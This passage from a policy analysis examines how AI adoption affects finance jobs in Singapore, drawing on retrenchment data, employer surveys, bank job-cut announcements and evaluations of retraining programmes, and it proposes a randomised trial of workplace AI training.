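Finance workers also face a higher risk of retrenchment than most. The ministry's vacancy figures imply that finance firms with at least 25 employees had about 190,000 staff in March 2026. They retrenched 610 people that quarter, or about 3.2 in every 1,000, twice the rate for the whole economy.

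But many of the same firms were hiring. The ministry counts finance employment more broadly than the regulator does and includes self-employed insurance agents. On this measure, the sector had about 240,000 workers in March 2026, roughly 2% more than a year earlier. It added 10,300 jobs in the first nine months of 2025 and lost 2,600 over the next six months. Self-employed people in insurance accounted for most of the fall in resident employment in early 2026, while financial institutions' own workforce grew.

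Vacancies in financial services have been erratic. They rose from 4,300 to 5,800 in the first quarter of 2026. Leow, in *When growth sectors shed workers, it’s time to mind the gap*, reported that they fell by 22.4% in the second quarter. That left about 4,500, slightly more than in December.

### Who loses their job and what happens next

Finance firms retrenched 610 people in early 2026, of whom 590 were professionals, managers, executives or technicians and only about ten were clerical, sales or service workers. This may not contradict Khan's forecast that clerical workers are among those most at risk from AI. The vacancy figures suggest that the larger finance firms employ only about 10,000 clerical, sales and service workers, and the ministry may well class many operations analysts as professionals or technicians.

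Across the economy, 3.1 in every 1,000 resident employees in their fifties lost their jobs that quarter, compared with 0.8 in every 1,000 under 30. Six months after retrenchment, 52% of those in their fifties had a new job, compared with 87% of those under 30.

Finding a new job became harder in the following quarter, when the six-month rate for all residents fell from 60.7% to 54.9%. Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, told Parliament in October that financial services had recorded the lowest six-month rate for retrenched professionals more often than any other sector over the previous 14 quarters, according to The Business Times' *Retrenched PMETs who return on lower pay see median 25% wage cut* (2026).

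About seven in ten retrenched professionals across all sectors found a new job within a year, and about eight in ten within two. Around 60% of those who found work earned more than before. Among those who earned less, the median pay cut was 25%.

Singapore law doesn't require employers to pay retrenchment benefits. The tripartite norm is two weeks' to one month's salary for each year of service, so the compliance officer would get roughly S$37,000 to S$80,000 after ten years. About 88% of employers that retrenched staff in 2025 paid benefits, according to The Straits Times' *MOM weighs ‘action’ against firms that can afford retrenchment benefits but refuse* (2026).

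Firms must notify the ministry of layoffs within five working days of telling the affected staff. By then some people have already left, and NTUC's employment institute has struggled to contact them. Lau said the government, employers and unions were considering earlier notification. This would help career advisers reach the displaced finance workers they are supposed to support.

### The ministry's survey of firms that use AI

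The retrenchment figures don't identify jobs lost to AI, so officials have relied heavily on a separate survey of employers. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Among Firms* (Soon, 2026), published in April, reports the results. The ministry surveyed 2,560 private-sector establishments with 486,600 workers between January and March 2026. It asked how far they had adopted AI, what difficulties they faced and what had happened to jobs.

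Some 28.5% of firms said they had adopted AI, but this includes 7.4% that were only planning to use it. The questions about jobs covered the remaining 21.1%, which were piloting AI, had built it into their processes or had employees actively using it. These firms reported the following effects:

| Effect of adopting AI | Share of firms using or piloting it |
|---|---|
| Redesigned jobs | 18.9% |
| Created AI-related jobs | 13.9% |
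| Moved workers to new roles | 11.2% |
| Hired less | 8.5% |
| Changed their use of contract or outsourced workers | 8.2% |
| Reduced headcount | 6.2% |

Only about 1.3% of all firms had reduced headcount because of AI, and 1.8% had hired less. Soon concluded that AI was complementing workers and that there was little evidence of widespread displacement. Mothership (2026) reported that Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, also said in May 2026 that AI was augmenting labour in Singapore rather than replacing it.

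That is a fair reading for early 2026, but the survey is weaker evidence about banks. Its percentages count firms, so they don't measure how many workers were affected. If an insurance broker with 12 staff changes nothing and a bank with 12,000 cuts 1,000 jobs, 50% of the firms have reduced headcount, but their combined workforce has shrunk by about 8%. Large firms are also much more likely to use AI (76.4% of those with more than 500 employees, compared with 23.9% of those with fewer than 25).

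A member of parliament asked the Ministry of Manpower for the job effects of AI adoption by firm size. The ministry gave adoption rates by size in its *Written Answer to PQ on Breakdown of AI adopting firms* (2026) and said that larger firms were more likely to report redesigned jobs, new AI jobs and redeployment. It did not give the share of large firms that had cut staff.

Soon reported an AI adoption rate of 56.4% in finance, the third highest of any sector, but gave the effects on jobs only for all sectors combined. Finance firms might have cut jobs more often than average because they use AI more intensively, or less often because their business was growing.

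In a footnote, Soon explained that "lower hiring activity" meant having no plans to expand hiring. A bank that replaces everyone who leaves but doesn't plan to grow could therefore give the same answer to the hiring question as one that has stopped recruiting.

At most 44% of firms using AI had redesigned jobs, created AI jobs or moved workers to new roles, so the survey also does not show that most firms are redesigning jobs instead of cutting them. The 44% figure assumes that no firm reported more than one of these changes. Among firms with more than 500 employees, 73.3% had started or planned internal AI training, but only 22.5% had started or planned job redesign and career pathways, the harder part of the pledge.

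The ministry finished its fieldwork in March, just before retrenchments rose by a fifth. Repeating the survey in early 2027, with separate job figures for finance, would be much more useful than continuing to quote the 6.2%.

### Cuts that banks have announced

Banks have been more specific about their plans, although most of the numbers are global.

| Bank | Announced or reported plans | Signed the pledge? |
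|---|---|---|
| DBS | About 4,000 fewer temporary and contract roles over three years; no layoffs of permanent staff | Yes |
| OCBC | No AI-related job cuts | Yes |
| UOB | No AI-related job cuts | Yes |
| Goldman Sachs | Has told staff to expect more job cuts | Yes |
| Standard Chartered | More than 7,000 job cuts over four years | Not among the eight named |
| HSBC | Changes that could affect about 20,000 roles | Not among the eight named |
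| Barclays | 5,000 job cuts in 2026 | Not among the eight named |

The last three banks may still be among the 15 signatories that the press did not name.

The 4,000 roles in DBS's 2025 announcement are spread across all the bank's markets, Marketing-Interactive reported, so the number in Singapore will be smaller. The bank expects to cut the roles as contracts end. Jobs lost this way would not count as retrenchments, because the ministry counts a contract worker as retrenched only if the employer ends the contract early. Finance firms retrenched about 20 contract workers in 2025.

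DBS's promise to its permanent staff still has some value, because it covers the people who would otherwise worry most about helping to automate their own work. But temporary staff bear more of the risk and have less reason to expect a long retraining programme.

According to The Straits Times, OCBC and UOB have said they aren't making AI-related job cuts. This covers only what they are doing now. They could still cut jobs for other reasons, and a bank has some choice over which reason it gives for a cut.

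Standard Chartered announced its cuts on 19 May 2026 as it increased its use of AI. The next day, Georges Elhedery, HSBC's chief executive, said that generative AI would "destroy certain jobs" and "create new jobs". Gan responded that financial firms in Singapore should use AI to create better jobs and train people for them, not only to reduce costs, according to Allwork.Space's *Singapore Tells Financial Firms AI Adoption Must Create Jobs, Not Just Savings* (2026).

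The HSBC estimate is less firm than the others because it comes from unnamed people familiar with the bank's thinking. The cuts would affect about 10% of HSBC's workforce, mostly in global service centres and other jobs that don't involve clients. In November the bank was moving finance staff in India into fewer cities, and employees expected the move to affect several hundred roles, according to The Business Times' *HSBC reorganises India support roles, impacting hundreds of jobs* (2026). Consolidating offices saves money with or without AI, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of HSBC's cuts to AI.

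Barclays plans to cut 5,000 jobs, about 60% of them in support functions, including among software developers, according to The Business Times' *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-fuelled push to lower costs* (2026). Its chief executive said the bank would use AI at scale, but called it "the icing on the cake, not the cake". The newspaper also listed Barclays among private banks that are expanding their teams in Singapore. A bank can therefore cut thousands of jobs worldwide and still employ more people in Singapore, if its jobs there mainly involve serving wealthy clients.

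### Shrinking without retrenchment

Retrenchment figures could miss much of AI's effect because, as Walter Theseira argues, firms can shrink just by leaving posts empty. He told Bloomberg that large firms prefer to avoid layoffs, especially when the government watches them closely. Official attention encourages banks to keep their training promises, but it also gives them a reason to cut jobs without layoffs.

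The numbers add up quickly. This is what happens to a bank with 1,000 staff that replaces nobody:

| Share of staff leaving each year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 810 | 729 |
| 7% | 930 | 865 | 804 |

If 10% of staff leave each year, the bank loses 27% of its workforce in three years without retrenching anyone. The 7% row is closer to current conditions because finance employees resigned at an average rate of 0.6% a month in early 2026, the lowest the ministry has recorded for the sector. At 7% a year, the bank would still be a fifth smaller after three years.

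The ministry described a similar pattern across the whole economy in 2025, saying that firms were "managing headcount through natural attrition rather than actively laying off workers" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Singapore sees more retrenchments in third quarter*, 2025).

Finance as a whole had not started to shrink this way by March 2026. Firms with at least 25 employees recruited 1.1% of their workforce each month, nearly two people for every one who resigned. For a workforce of 190,000, that is roughly 6,300 recruits and 3,400 resignations in the quarter. Theseira may still be right about many banks or departments, since a bank can leave ten payments jobs unfilled while it hires 20 private bankers. The published figures aren't detailed enough to show this.

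Banks also can't rely as much on attrition to avoid retrenchments when fewer people resign. In 2023, finance staff resigned at a rate of 1.1% a month. At that rate, a bank with 10,000 employees could expect to lose about 1,240 in a year, so it could cut 1,000 posts without retrenching anyone. At the current rate, it would lose only about 700 and have to retrench 300 to make the same cut. Ng (2026) reports in *MOM plans to increase worker support ahead of job market shifts* that Lau has spoken of "job hugging", in which workers cling to their current jobs. Lower turnover may therefore account for some of the rise in retrenchments, even if banks want to cut no more jobs than before.

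Jochen Wirtz's advice to freeze hiring and retrain existing staff is sensible for a bank that expects AI to do much more of its work within a few years. Existing employees know the bank's products and systems, and the bank can start hiring again if AI turns out to be less useful than expected.

But Wirtz's plan protects people who already have jobs by making it harder for others to get one. If a bank normally fills 40 posts a year with new graduates, a three-year hiring freeze removes 120 openings. The 120 graduates who would have been hired would not appear in the retrenchment statistics. The bank would also have few people with one to three years' experience when the freeze ended.

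### Entry-level jobs

Speaking publicly to DBS's chief executive on 12 October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong worried that AI might be breaking the "bottom rung" of the career ladder. He recalled learning as a young civil servant by taking notes, drafting speeches and preparing slides for his superiors. AI will do that routine work, he said, but employers should be careful not to automate away what people learn from it. The government is considering whether it needs new schemes to get firms to train and mentor the young, according to CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder*.

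Wong spoke mainly about training for young people who have jobs. Michael Spence, a Stanford economist, said in November that AI was already starting to displace young people in professional services and finance. He argued that an investment bank can't simply decide it no longer needs them, because it will need experienced people in ten years. If AI does the work that used to train juniors, the bank has to invent another way to train them.

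Spence is right about the industry, but an individual bank can save the cost of training juniors now and hire experienced people from its rivals later. If enough banks do this, there will be few experienced people to hire. This is a good reason for the government to pay for some of the training, or for banks to agree to share the burden, as the 23 firms did in general terms.

Ravi Menon, a former managing director of MAS, said at the same event that entry-level jobs come under pressure first, but that junior staff tend to gain more from AI than their senior colleagues do. He argued that whether AI helps or replaces junior staff is a choice, according to The Business Times' *AI can ‘lift or remove the junior worker’* (2026).

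The two effects can also happen together. If AI lets a first-year analyst do the work of a third-year one, a bank may decide it needs six analysts instead of ten. The six learn faster and perhaps earn more, while the other four have to look for work elsewhere. The bank makes the choice Menon described, and its decision will depend heavily on how much extra work there is for analysts.

National figures on young people are mixed. Those under 30 are the least likely to be retrenched. The ministry counted 32,800 entry-level vacancies for professionals and technicians in March 2026, and described them as broadly stable in June. But its examples of these jobs include nurses, social workers, preschool teachers, auditors and IT support staff, and most of them may not suit a finance graduate who hoped to become a bank analyst.

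Unemployment among residents under 30 rose from 5.8% to 6.2% between December and March. The ministry thought this probably reflected young people moving between short vacation jobs. That can't explain the rise in long-term unemployment, which counts only people out of work for at least 25 weeks. The long-term rate for under-30s rose from an average of 0.7% in 2023 to a still low 1.5% in March 2026. By October Lau was telling Parliament that new graduates were taking longer to find jobs, according to CNA's *Fresh grads taking longer to secure jobs* (2026).

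These figures cover all sectors, and graduates can struggle for reasons unrelated to AI, such as employers' caution about the economy. Testing Spence's claim for Singapore would require knowing how many graduates each bank hired before and after it adopted AI. Banks have those numbers and could share them through the Co-Lab.

### AI, restructuring and weak demand

Officials usually attribute the retrenchments to restructuring. In the first quarter of 2026, employers gave reorganisation or restructuring as a reason for 74% of retrenchments across the economy. In finance, they gave it for 580 of 610 retrenchments (95%) and cited moves overseas for about 30. Employers could give more than one reason.

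A bank may restructure because it has adopted AI, so attributing retrenchments to restructuring doesn't rule out AI as a cause. The Ministry of Manpower made this point in its *Written Answer to PQ on Drivers of degree holder retrenchments* (2026). The ministry's survey has no separate category for AI, so AI might have played a part in anything from none to nearly all of the finance retrenchments that quarter.

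Patrick Tay, the NTUC leader and member of parliament, asked the Ministry of Manpower in 2025 to publish quarterly figures for retrenchments in which employers cited AI. The ministry replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Statistics on AI-related Retrenchments* (2025) that restructuring, which might result from AI, had generally accounted for 60 to 70% of retrenchments since 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was above 75%. The increase could reflect a growing role for AI, but also firms reorganising for other reasons.

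Adding AI to the list of reasons would help only partly. Suppose a bank merges two payments teams, buys an AI tool to check documents and moves some of the remaining work to Chennai. If 50 people lose their jobs, nobody can say exactly how many of them the AI tool replaced. The bank may also give different answers to different audiences, stressing AI to investors who want lower costs and restructuring to a government that wants AI to create jobs.

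Weak demand is a poor explanation for the job losses in finance. Leow reported that the sector grew by 6.2% in the second quarter of 2026, even as it retrenched staff. In the first quarter, finance employers attributed almost no retrenchments to a recession or a downturn in their industry. Weak confidence may have affected hiring more than retrenchments. Across the economy, the share of firms that expected to hire within three months fell from 54.6% in February to 44.6% in March, as geopolitical tensions grew, and was 42.3% in September.

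Maybank economist Chua Hak Bin told Leow that the AI boom was disrupting services and "destroying more jobs than creating new jobs". In October he described the labour market as "low hire, low quit" and expected wider use of AI to keep it that way. UOB's Jester Koh was more cautious, saying the third-quarter retrenchments possibly reflected displacement by AI alongside continued cost control, according to The Business Times' *Singapore Q3 retrenchments rise to 4,800; resident unemployment edges up to 3%*.

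Other analysts are less alarmed. Lewis Garrad of the professional services firm Marsh called the retrenchments "targeted rather than broad-based" and suggested that firms were moving towards higher-value jobs. Chua Han Teng, an economist at DBS, expected any further rise in retrenchments and unemployment to be limited in the near term. The Ministry of Manpower argued in its *Written Answer to PQ on Salary Premium for Workers with AI Skills* that high retrenchment among finance professionals indicates restructuring, not falling demand for them.

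Chua Hak Bin's stronger claim doesn't fit the finance figures so far. Financial institutions' own workforce was still growing in early 2026, and resident employment in financial services grew again in the second quarter. He has a better case on hiring, but AI probably explains only part of the decline. Finance firms' monthly recruitment rate fell from 1.3% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.1% a year later, while the resignation rate fell from 0.7% to 0.6%, so about half of the drop in hiring could be because firms had fewer leavers to replace. Hiring and resignation rates across the economy have also been falling since late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, so AI can't have started the trend.

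Garrad's argument also needs more support. Retrenched finance professionals have often been the slowest to find work, even though they have relevant experience and the sector is growing. One would expect them to find work quickly if firms were mainly moving people into better jobs. The new jobs may need different skills, or firms may want younger or cheaper people for them.

AI has probably contributed to some of the cuts, particularly in support jobs, but nobody has published a credible estimate of how many. Ang Boon Heng, who directs the ministry's statistics department, said in September that it had not yet established AI's contribution and was still studying it. Lau gave Parliament much the same answer two weeks later.

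The ministry could make faster progress with data it already has. Its survey shows which firms use AI and how deeply, and its administrative records cover employment. It could compare hiring, departures and retrenchments at finance firms that adopted AI early with those at similar firms that adopted it later. Separate results for employees under 30 would show whether entry-level jobs are disappearing.

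## Studies that measure the effect of training

In 2022 Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, told Parliament that about nine in ten people in Singapore's career conversion programmes still had jobs two years after starting, which he called encouraging. Singapore's Leader of the Opposition (2022) published his reply in *Wage Increases for Workers Who Attended Workforce Singapore-Supported Programmes*. Government economists later compared participants in the main version of the programme with similar people who had not taken part. After two years, 90.3% of participants were in work, compared with 86.6% of the others. So about four in every 100 participants had jobs because of the programme.

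IBF's count of trained staff lacks this kind of comparison too, so it can't show what the training achieved.

### Selection bias and comparison groups

People who take training courses often differ from people who don't. Suppose a bank offers an optional AI course and a year later has promoted 20% of those who took it and 10% of those who didn't. The course may have helped, but ambitious employees are more likely both to sign up and to be promoted. Economists call this selection bias. It can also make training look worse than it is, for example if the bank sends mainly people whose jobs it expects to cut.

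A randomised trial avoids the problem by using a lottery to decide who trains. With enough people, the two groups will be about equally ambitious, experienced and well paid at the start, so the training is the most likely explanation for any large difference later.

In a quasi-experiment, researchers don't control who trains, so they look for a similar comparison group. They often match each trainee with an untrained person of the same age, industry and earnings history. Many also compare changes in pay instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences. If trained clerks' pay rises from S$5,000 to S$5,400 a month while similar untrained clerks' pay rises from S$4,800 to S$5,050, the estimated effect is S$400 minus S$250, or S$150 a month. The method works only if both groups would have had similar pay rises without the training.

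The pledge's effect will be harder to measure once the 23 firms have trained everyone, because no untrained staff will be left to compare with the trained ones.

### Short modules and full qualifications in Singapore

Singapore's Workforce Skills Qualifications are national certificates in job skills. People can take one short module or complete enough modules for a full qualification. The trade ministry measured the value of both in *Returns to Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training*, an article in its Economic Survey of Singapore for 2018.

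The ministry compared people who trained between 2011 and 2014 with similar people who trained two years later. For example, it would compare the 2013 pay of someone who trained in 2012 with that of someone who trained in 2014. Both were motivated enough to train, but only the first had done so by 2013.

A single module raised real pay by 0.8% in the following year, and a full qualification raised it by 5.8%. For a clerk earning S$6,000 a month, that would be an extra S$48 or S$348 a month. For people who were out of work, completing a module raised the chance of having a job the next year by 3.5 percentage points, and completing a full qualification raised it by 2.6 points.

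These estimates could be somewhat too high. If people sign up for training because their pay has stalled, the comparison group's pay was unusually low when the ministry measured it. But the study follows people for only a year, so it may miss benefits that take longer to appear.

A single module most closely matches the pledge's basic course, because it is short and many of the people who took one had jobs. But 38% of them were low-wage workers, who earned at most S$2,000 a month. The modules also covered many subjects, and the data predate generative AI. A gain of around 1% is a reasonable guess for the basic AI course.

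However, the Institute for Adult Learning (2025), a Singapore research and training centre, found that structured training alone doesn't bring significant wage returns. It also found that people's occupations and job design strongly affect how they build skills. This supports IBF's decision to include managers in its job redesign pilot with Ngee Ann Polytechnic.

Longer courses have done better. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2024) found that working adults who completed a post-diploma course earned 4.6% to 10.8% more than their comparison groups, or roughly S$300 to S$540 a month. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025) cites a premium of around 6% to 11% for polytechnic and technical institute graduates who combined work with further study instead of going straight into a job. These results are more relevant to UOB's graduate programme than to a few hours of training in writing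 prompts.

### Career conversion

The evidence for the Career Conversion Programme, which subsidises salaries during retraining, is fairly good. The trade ministry published *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme* in February 2025. For this study, two economists at the manpower ministry followed more than 17,900 people across all sectors who had joined a new employer through the programme between 2017 and 2022.

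The economists matched participants with people of the same age and gender who had similar jobs and earnings histories. Participants' pay was 2.5% higher than it would otherwise have been in the year they joined, and 5.8% to 6.5% higher in each of the next four years. Between three months and two years after joining, they were also 3.9 percentage points more likely to be in work, on average.

Over the four years after joining, pay was 8.8% higher for participants aged 40 and over and 5.7% higher for younger ones. The economists thought the larger salary subsidy for older workers had probably persuaded firms to hire them. This is encouraging for retrenched finance staff in their fifties, who find it much harder than younger people to get another job. Clerical and other non-professional workers gained more than professionals and managers (7.0% against 5.0%).

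The subsidy is unlikely to explain the whole employment gap. Employers have a reason to keep workers while the government pays most of their salaries, but few of the programmes in the study lasted longer than a year, and the gap was still 3.7 points after two years.

The pay estimate is harder to interpret because everyone in the programme had just changed jobs, while people in the comparison group for pay had not necessarily done so. People often change jobs for better pay, so some of the 6% could come from the move rather than the training. For the employment estimate, the economists compared participants with people who had also started a new job. But they left out participants with less than three months at the new firm and don't mention doing the same for the comparison group, so this estimate may be a little high.

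The study doesn't cover existing employees who retrain for a redesigned role at the same firm, which is what the 23 firms mostly intend. A clerk who stays at her bank may get a smaller pay rise than someone who moves to a new employer, but she also faces less risk because she already has a job.

### Training that employers pay for

*Firm-Level Returns to Employer-Sponsored Training* (2021), a study by the trade ministry, used data on 88,600 firms from 2010 to 2018. It compared each firm's results in years when it trained more of its staff with its results in years when it trained fewer, after allowing for trends in its industry.

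When a firm raised the share of local staff it sponsored for training by ten percentage points, the ministry found these effects:

| Outcome | Average effect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.7% | Four years |
| Number of local staff | +0.5% | Four years |
| Output per worker | +2.2% | Two years |
| Share of local staff who stay at the firm | +0.6 percentage points | Year of training |

For a firm with 1,000 local employees, training another 100 of them would mean about five more jobs. Output per worker and employment rose together, which is what Gan hopes will happen in finance. Firms may train more people because they are already growing, so the ministry allowed for each firm's own growth trend. The results were similar, although this adjustment may not account for firms that trained people for a sudden expansion.

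However, the data included an average of 24,800 small and medium-sized firms a year and only 700 larger ones. For the larger firms, the ministry found no statistically significant effect on revenue, employment or productivity. It attributed this to the small sample, so training may also have helped larger firms.

The only clear result for large firms was that staff were 0.8 percentage points more likely to stay. This helps a bank that wants to keep its staff, but makes it slightly harder to reduce headcount through attrition.

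The study resembles the pledge in one important way, since employers sponsored their existing staff. But the typical firm that sponsored training did so for only about 13% of its local staff, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when a firm trains everyone.

### Retraining Americans from jobs exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of retraining and AI, uses records from the main US federal retraining programme. The programme mostly serves people who have lost their jobs or have low incomes, a group much worse off than most bank employees. Its courses range from nursing degrees to data analysis with Python.

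The records cover more than 1.6 million periods of training from 2012 to 2023, but the researchers could use only 108,215 because most records don't include people's jobs before and after. They matched each trainee with a similar person who had left the same kind of job and received job-search help but no training. Caseworkers decided who could train, so selection was partly a matter of luck. Caseworkers may also have favoured people they expected to succeed, but the two groups had similar earnings beforehand.

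Trainees from jobs highly exposed to AI, such as customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the comparison group in the nine months after the programme. This was a gain of about 14%, though still 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed jobs. (The amounts are in 2010 dollars.)

People who trained for another job with high exposure to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed jobs. The researchers measured the AI exposure of the job people were aiming for, not whether they learned to use AI, so this result isn't evidence that AI courses don't pay. Someone who trained as an office clerk, for example, could be in this group without ever having used AI.

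Based on this result, a credit operations analyst would probably do better, on average, by moving to a job that AI affects less rather than to transaction banking operations, the move that the Jobs Transformation Map suggests. But for 25% to 40% of occupations, people who moved to work more exposed to AI also earned more, and legal staff such as paralegals were among the most successful.

In a later version of their study, with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues put the gain for people from AI-exposed jobs at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute the increase mainly to people moving into less exposed jobs, and less to courses teaching skills that complement AI. In the earlier version, they also pointed to the shortage of workers in those years, which made employers more willing to hire newly trained people. Singapore's firms have become more cautious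 about hiring during 2026, so a retrained clerk there may find it harder to get a job.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) concludes that the same federal programme has largely failed to make workers more resilient to automation. But only a very small share of the people in that study received formal retraining, whereas Hyman and colleagues measured the gains of those who did. Both findings could be right if the training works but few people get it. The 2026 study adds that some people might benefit more from direct income support than from another course.

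Both studies are mainly relevant to someone like a payments clerk who loses her job and spends months training for a different occupation. On balance, they suggest that such training is worth paying for. But the average American trainee had earned about $40,000 a year, and many Singapore finance professionals have more to lose by starting again. The studies provide little evidence about short courses for people with secure jobs.

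### Danish workers whose employers adopted AI

A Danish study covers workers much more like the 80,000. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official pay records. They released an earlier version in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The workers came from 11 occupations, including financial advisers, accountants, customer support staff and office clerks.

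Employers' efforts went with much wider use of AI chatbots:

| What the employer did | Share of workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Just 7% of workers used chatbots every day if their employer took none of the three measures studied, compared with 28% if it took all three. Employers chose these policies themselves, so some of the difference may reflect greater enthusiasm for AI at the workplaces that adopted them. Still, it suggests that a bank can increase use considerably just by telling staff that it wants them to use AI.

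Wider use didn't lead to higher pay. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A bank that compared the salaries of its trained and untrained staff could easily mistake this kind of selection bias for an effect of training.

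When Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes over time, they found that chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and hours. They could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's launch. They also found no gain for daily users, or for people whose employers provided training and a company chatbot and encouraged them to use it. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

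The Danish result doesn't contradict the Singapore study of short modules, because the Danish study could not have distinguished a gain of 0.8% from zero. Together, the two studies suggest that a short course has little effect on average pay, at least in the first year or two.

AI adoption also did not lead to job losses. Total hours worked at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not fall relative to other workplaces, and the share of early-career staff hardly changed. Young people's employment had fallen in several occupations exposed to AI, but the firms that adopted chatbots weren't driving the decline. This is some of the best evidence against blaming AI for the shortage of entry-level jobs, although it can't rule out that firms that had not adopted AI hired less because they expected to adopt it.

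Training did coincide with new kinds of work. About 18% of chatbot users at workplaces with active policies had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8% where employers did nothing. Roughly a third of the new AI tasks involved checking output or handling ethics and compliance, similar to what the 23 firms expect of operations staff. The Danish results suggest that such work does appear but doesn't automatically bring higher pay.

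Workers reported smaller benefits from chatbots when their employers provided training without encouraging use than when their employers encouraged it. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers offer some of this training to prevent misuse, not to make people faster. Similarly, if the pledge's basic course prevents a leak of client data, it may be worth its cost to the bank even if it doesn't raise salaries.

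The most hopeful result is that chatbot users were more likely than others to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. But people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, with or without AI. The link was also no stronger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard note that financial advisers have less scope to make up for missing skills with chatbots, because they work with established IT systems.

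The Danish pay data end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use, so the lack of job losses by then is weak evidence about jobs in 2028. The finding on training may be a better guide to 2028, because a course that didn't raise pay when AI skills were scarce is unlikely to do so when they are common.

### Randomised trials of short AI courses

Most early workplace trials tested AI tools rather than training. For example, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 office workers for six months after half of them were given an AI tool built into their email and other software. Many staff at the 23 firms in the pledge already have such tools, so the pledge's effect depends on how much a course adds.

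Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on 388 employees at a large American retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. One group had to follow a set procedure for using AI in pairs, and it produced far fewer documents, of lower quality, than people left to use AI as they liked. Another group learned to treat AI as a partner in thinking, and its best documents were better. The experiment didn't measure effects on careers, but it shows that some instruction can be worse than none. A bank that makes its staff follow a rigid prompting procedure could slow them down.

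Two trials at banks are much closer to the training Singapore has pledged, although neither has published results yet. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (Roldan Mones, 2026), the more useful of the two, covers more than 700 relationship managers at about 300 branches of the Spanish bank BBVA in Spain and Mexico. Managers at half the branches, chosen at random by computer, attend a three-hour class on using AI for their paperwork, analysis and client meetings. Managers at the other branches have the same AI tools and take the class about six months later.

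The bank's records will show how much the managers use AI, how quickly they finish paperwork, how many clients they meet and how much business they win. The records will also include the managers' scores in the bank's bonus scheme, so the trial could reveal an effect on pay. The trial doesn't track whether trained managers are more likely to keep their jobs, and four months would be too short to measure that.

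The trial can detect only fairly large effects. Roldan Mones expects it to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.23 standard deviations, a measure of how much managers differ from one another. If managers average 20 client meetings a month, with a standard deviation of eight, the class would have to add about two meetings a month for the trial to have that chance of detecting the effect. A smaller improvement could still be worth three hours of a manager's time, so a finding of no significant effect wouldn't mean the class was useless.

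The second trial is larger than the first but measures less. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro 2026) describes a plan to divide about 10,000 employees of a large European bank into four equal groups, which receive a short AI course, emails encouraging them to use AI, both, or neither. The team includes researchers from BBVA and OpenAI. The main outcome is the number of messages each person sends to OpenAI's tools.

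More messages would show that the course changed habits, but use is a poor measure of skill, as Manulife's count of prompts illustrated. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in increasing use. The comparison with emails is still useful, because if a few emails work as well as a course, banks could spend less time on the basics and more on retraining people whose jobs are changing.

### A trial the Co-Lab could run

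The AI Workforce Co-Lab could copy the BBVA design, but follow people for longer and measure what happens to their careers. It should start with role-specific training and job redesign rather than the basic course, because more than half the staff have already taken that course and any effect it has on pay is probably too small to detect.

The table below estimates how many people a trial would need in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting effects of different sizes on pay. Danish workers' earnings changes over two years had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Pay at Singapore's banks may vary less, so the table also gives figures for a standard deviation of 10 points.

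| Effect on pay | If pay changes vary by 10 points | If pay changes vary by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (like a short module) | 2,450 | 22,100 |
| 2% | 390 | 3,500 |
| 5.8% (like a full qualification) | 50 | 420 |

If variation were the same as in Denmark, a trial of the basic course would need about 44,000 people, which is more than the roughly 40,000 the firms still had to train as of September 2026. A trial of longer retraining might need fewer than 1,000.

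Measuring the effect on job retention would require a larger trial than that. To detect a gain of 3.7 percentage points, which the career conversion study found after two years, the Co-Lab would need about 1,200 people in each group. If it assigned whole teams, it would need perhaps 1,600 in each group, because people in the same team tend to stay or leave for the same reasons. The two groups together would then include about 160 teams of 20 people, which is too many for most of the 23 firms alone but manageable for several large banks together.

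Randomly assigning whole teams rather than individuals makes sense because colleagues share what they learn, and a bank can't easily redesign a clerk's job without changing her colleagues' work. Within each bank, a computer could randomly pick half the operations teams to start retraining in early 2027, and the other half would start a year later. Banks rarely have enough coaches to retrain everyone at once, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. If AI is about to take over one team's work, though, the bank should train that team immediately and leave it out of the trial.

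The bank would record each person's pay, job and grade at the start, and again after six and twelve months. It should count everyone who was in the team on the day of the draw, including people who drop out of the course or leave the bank. Otherwise, a programme that half the staff abandon could look excellent because the figures would cover only the half who succeeded.

When employees move to another job within the bank, it should record whether the new job pays more and how exposed it is to AI. A clerk who becomes a fraud investigator on higher pay is better off, while one who moves to another payments team may soon be at risk again. For people who leave, the bank should record whether they resigned, retired, were retrenched or reached the end of a contract. It should also report the size of each team, to show whether any are shrinking through attrition.

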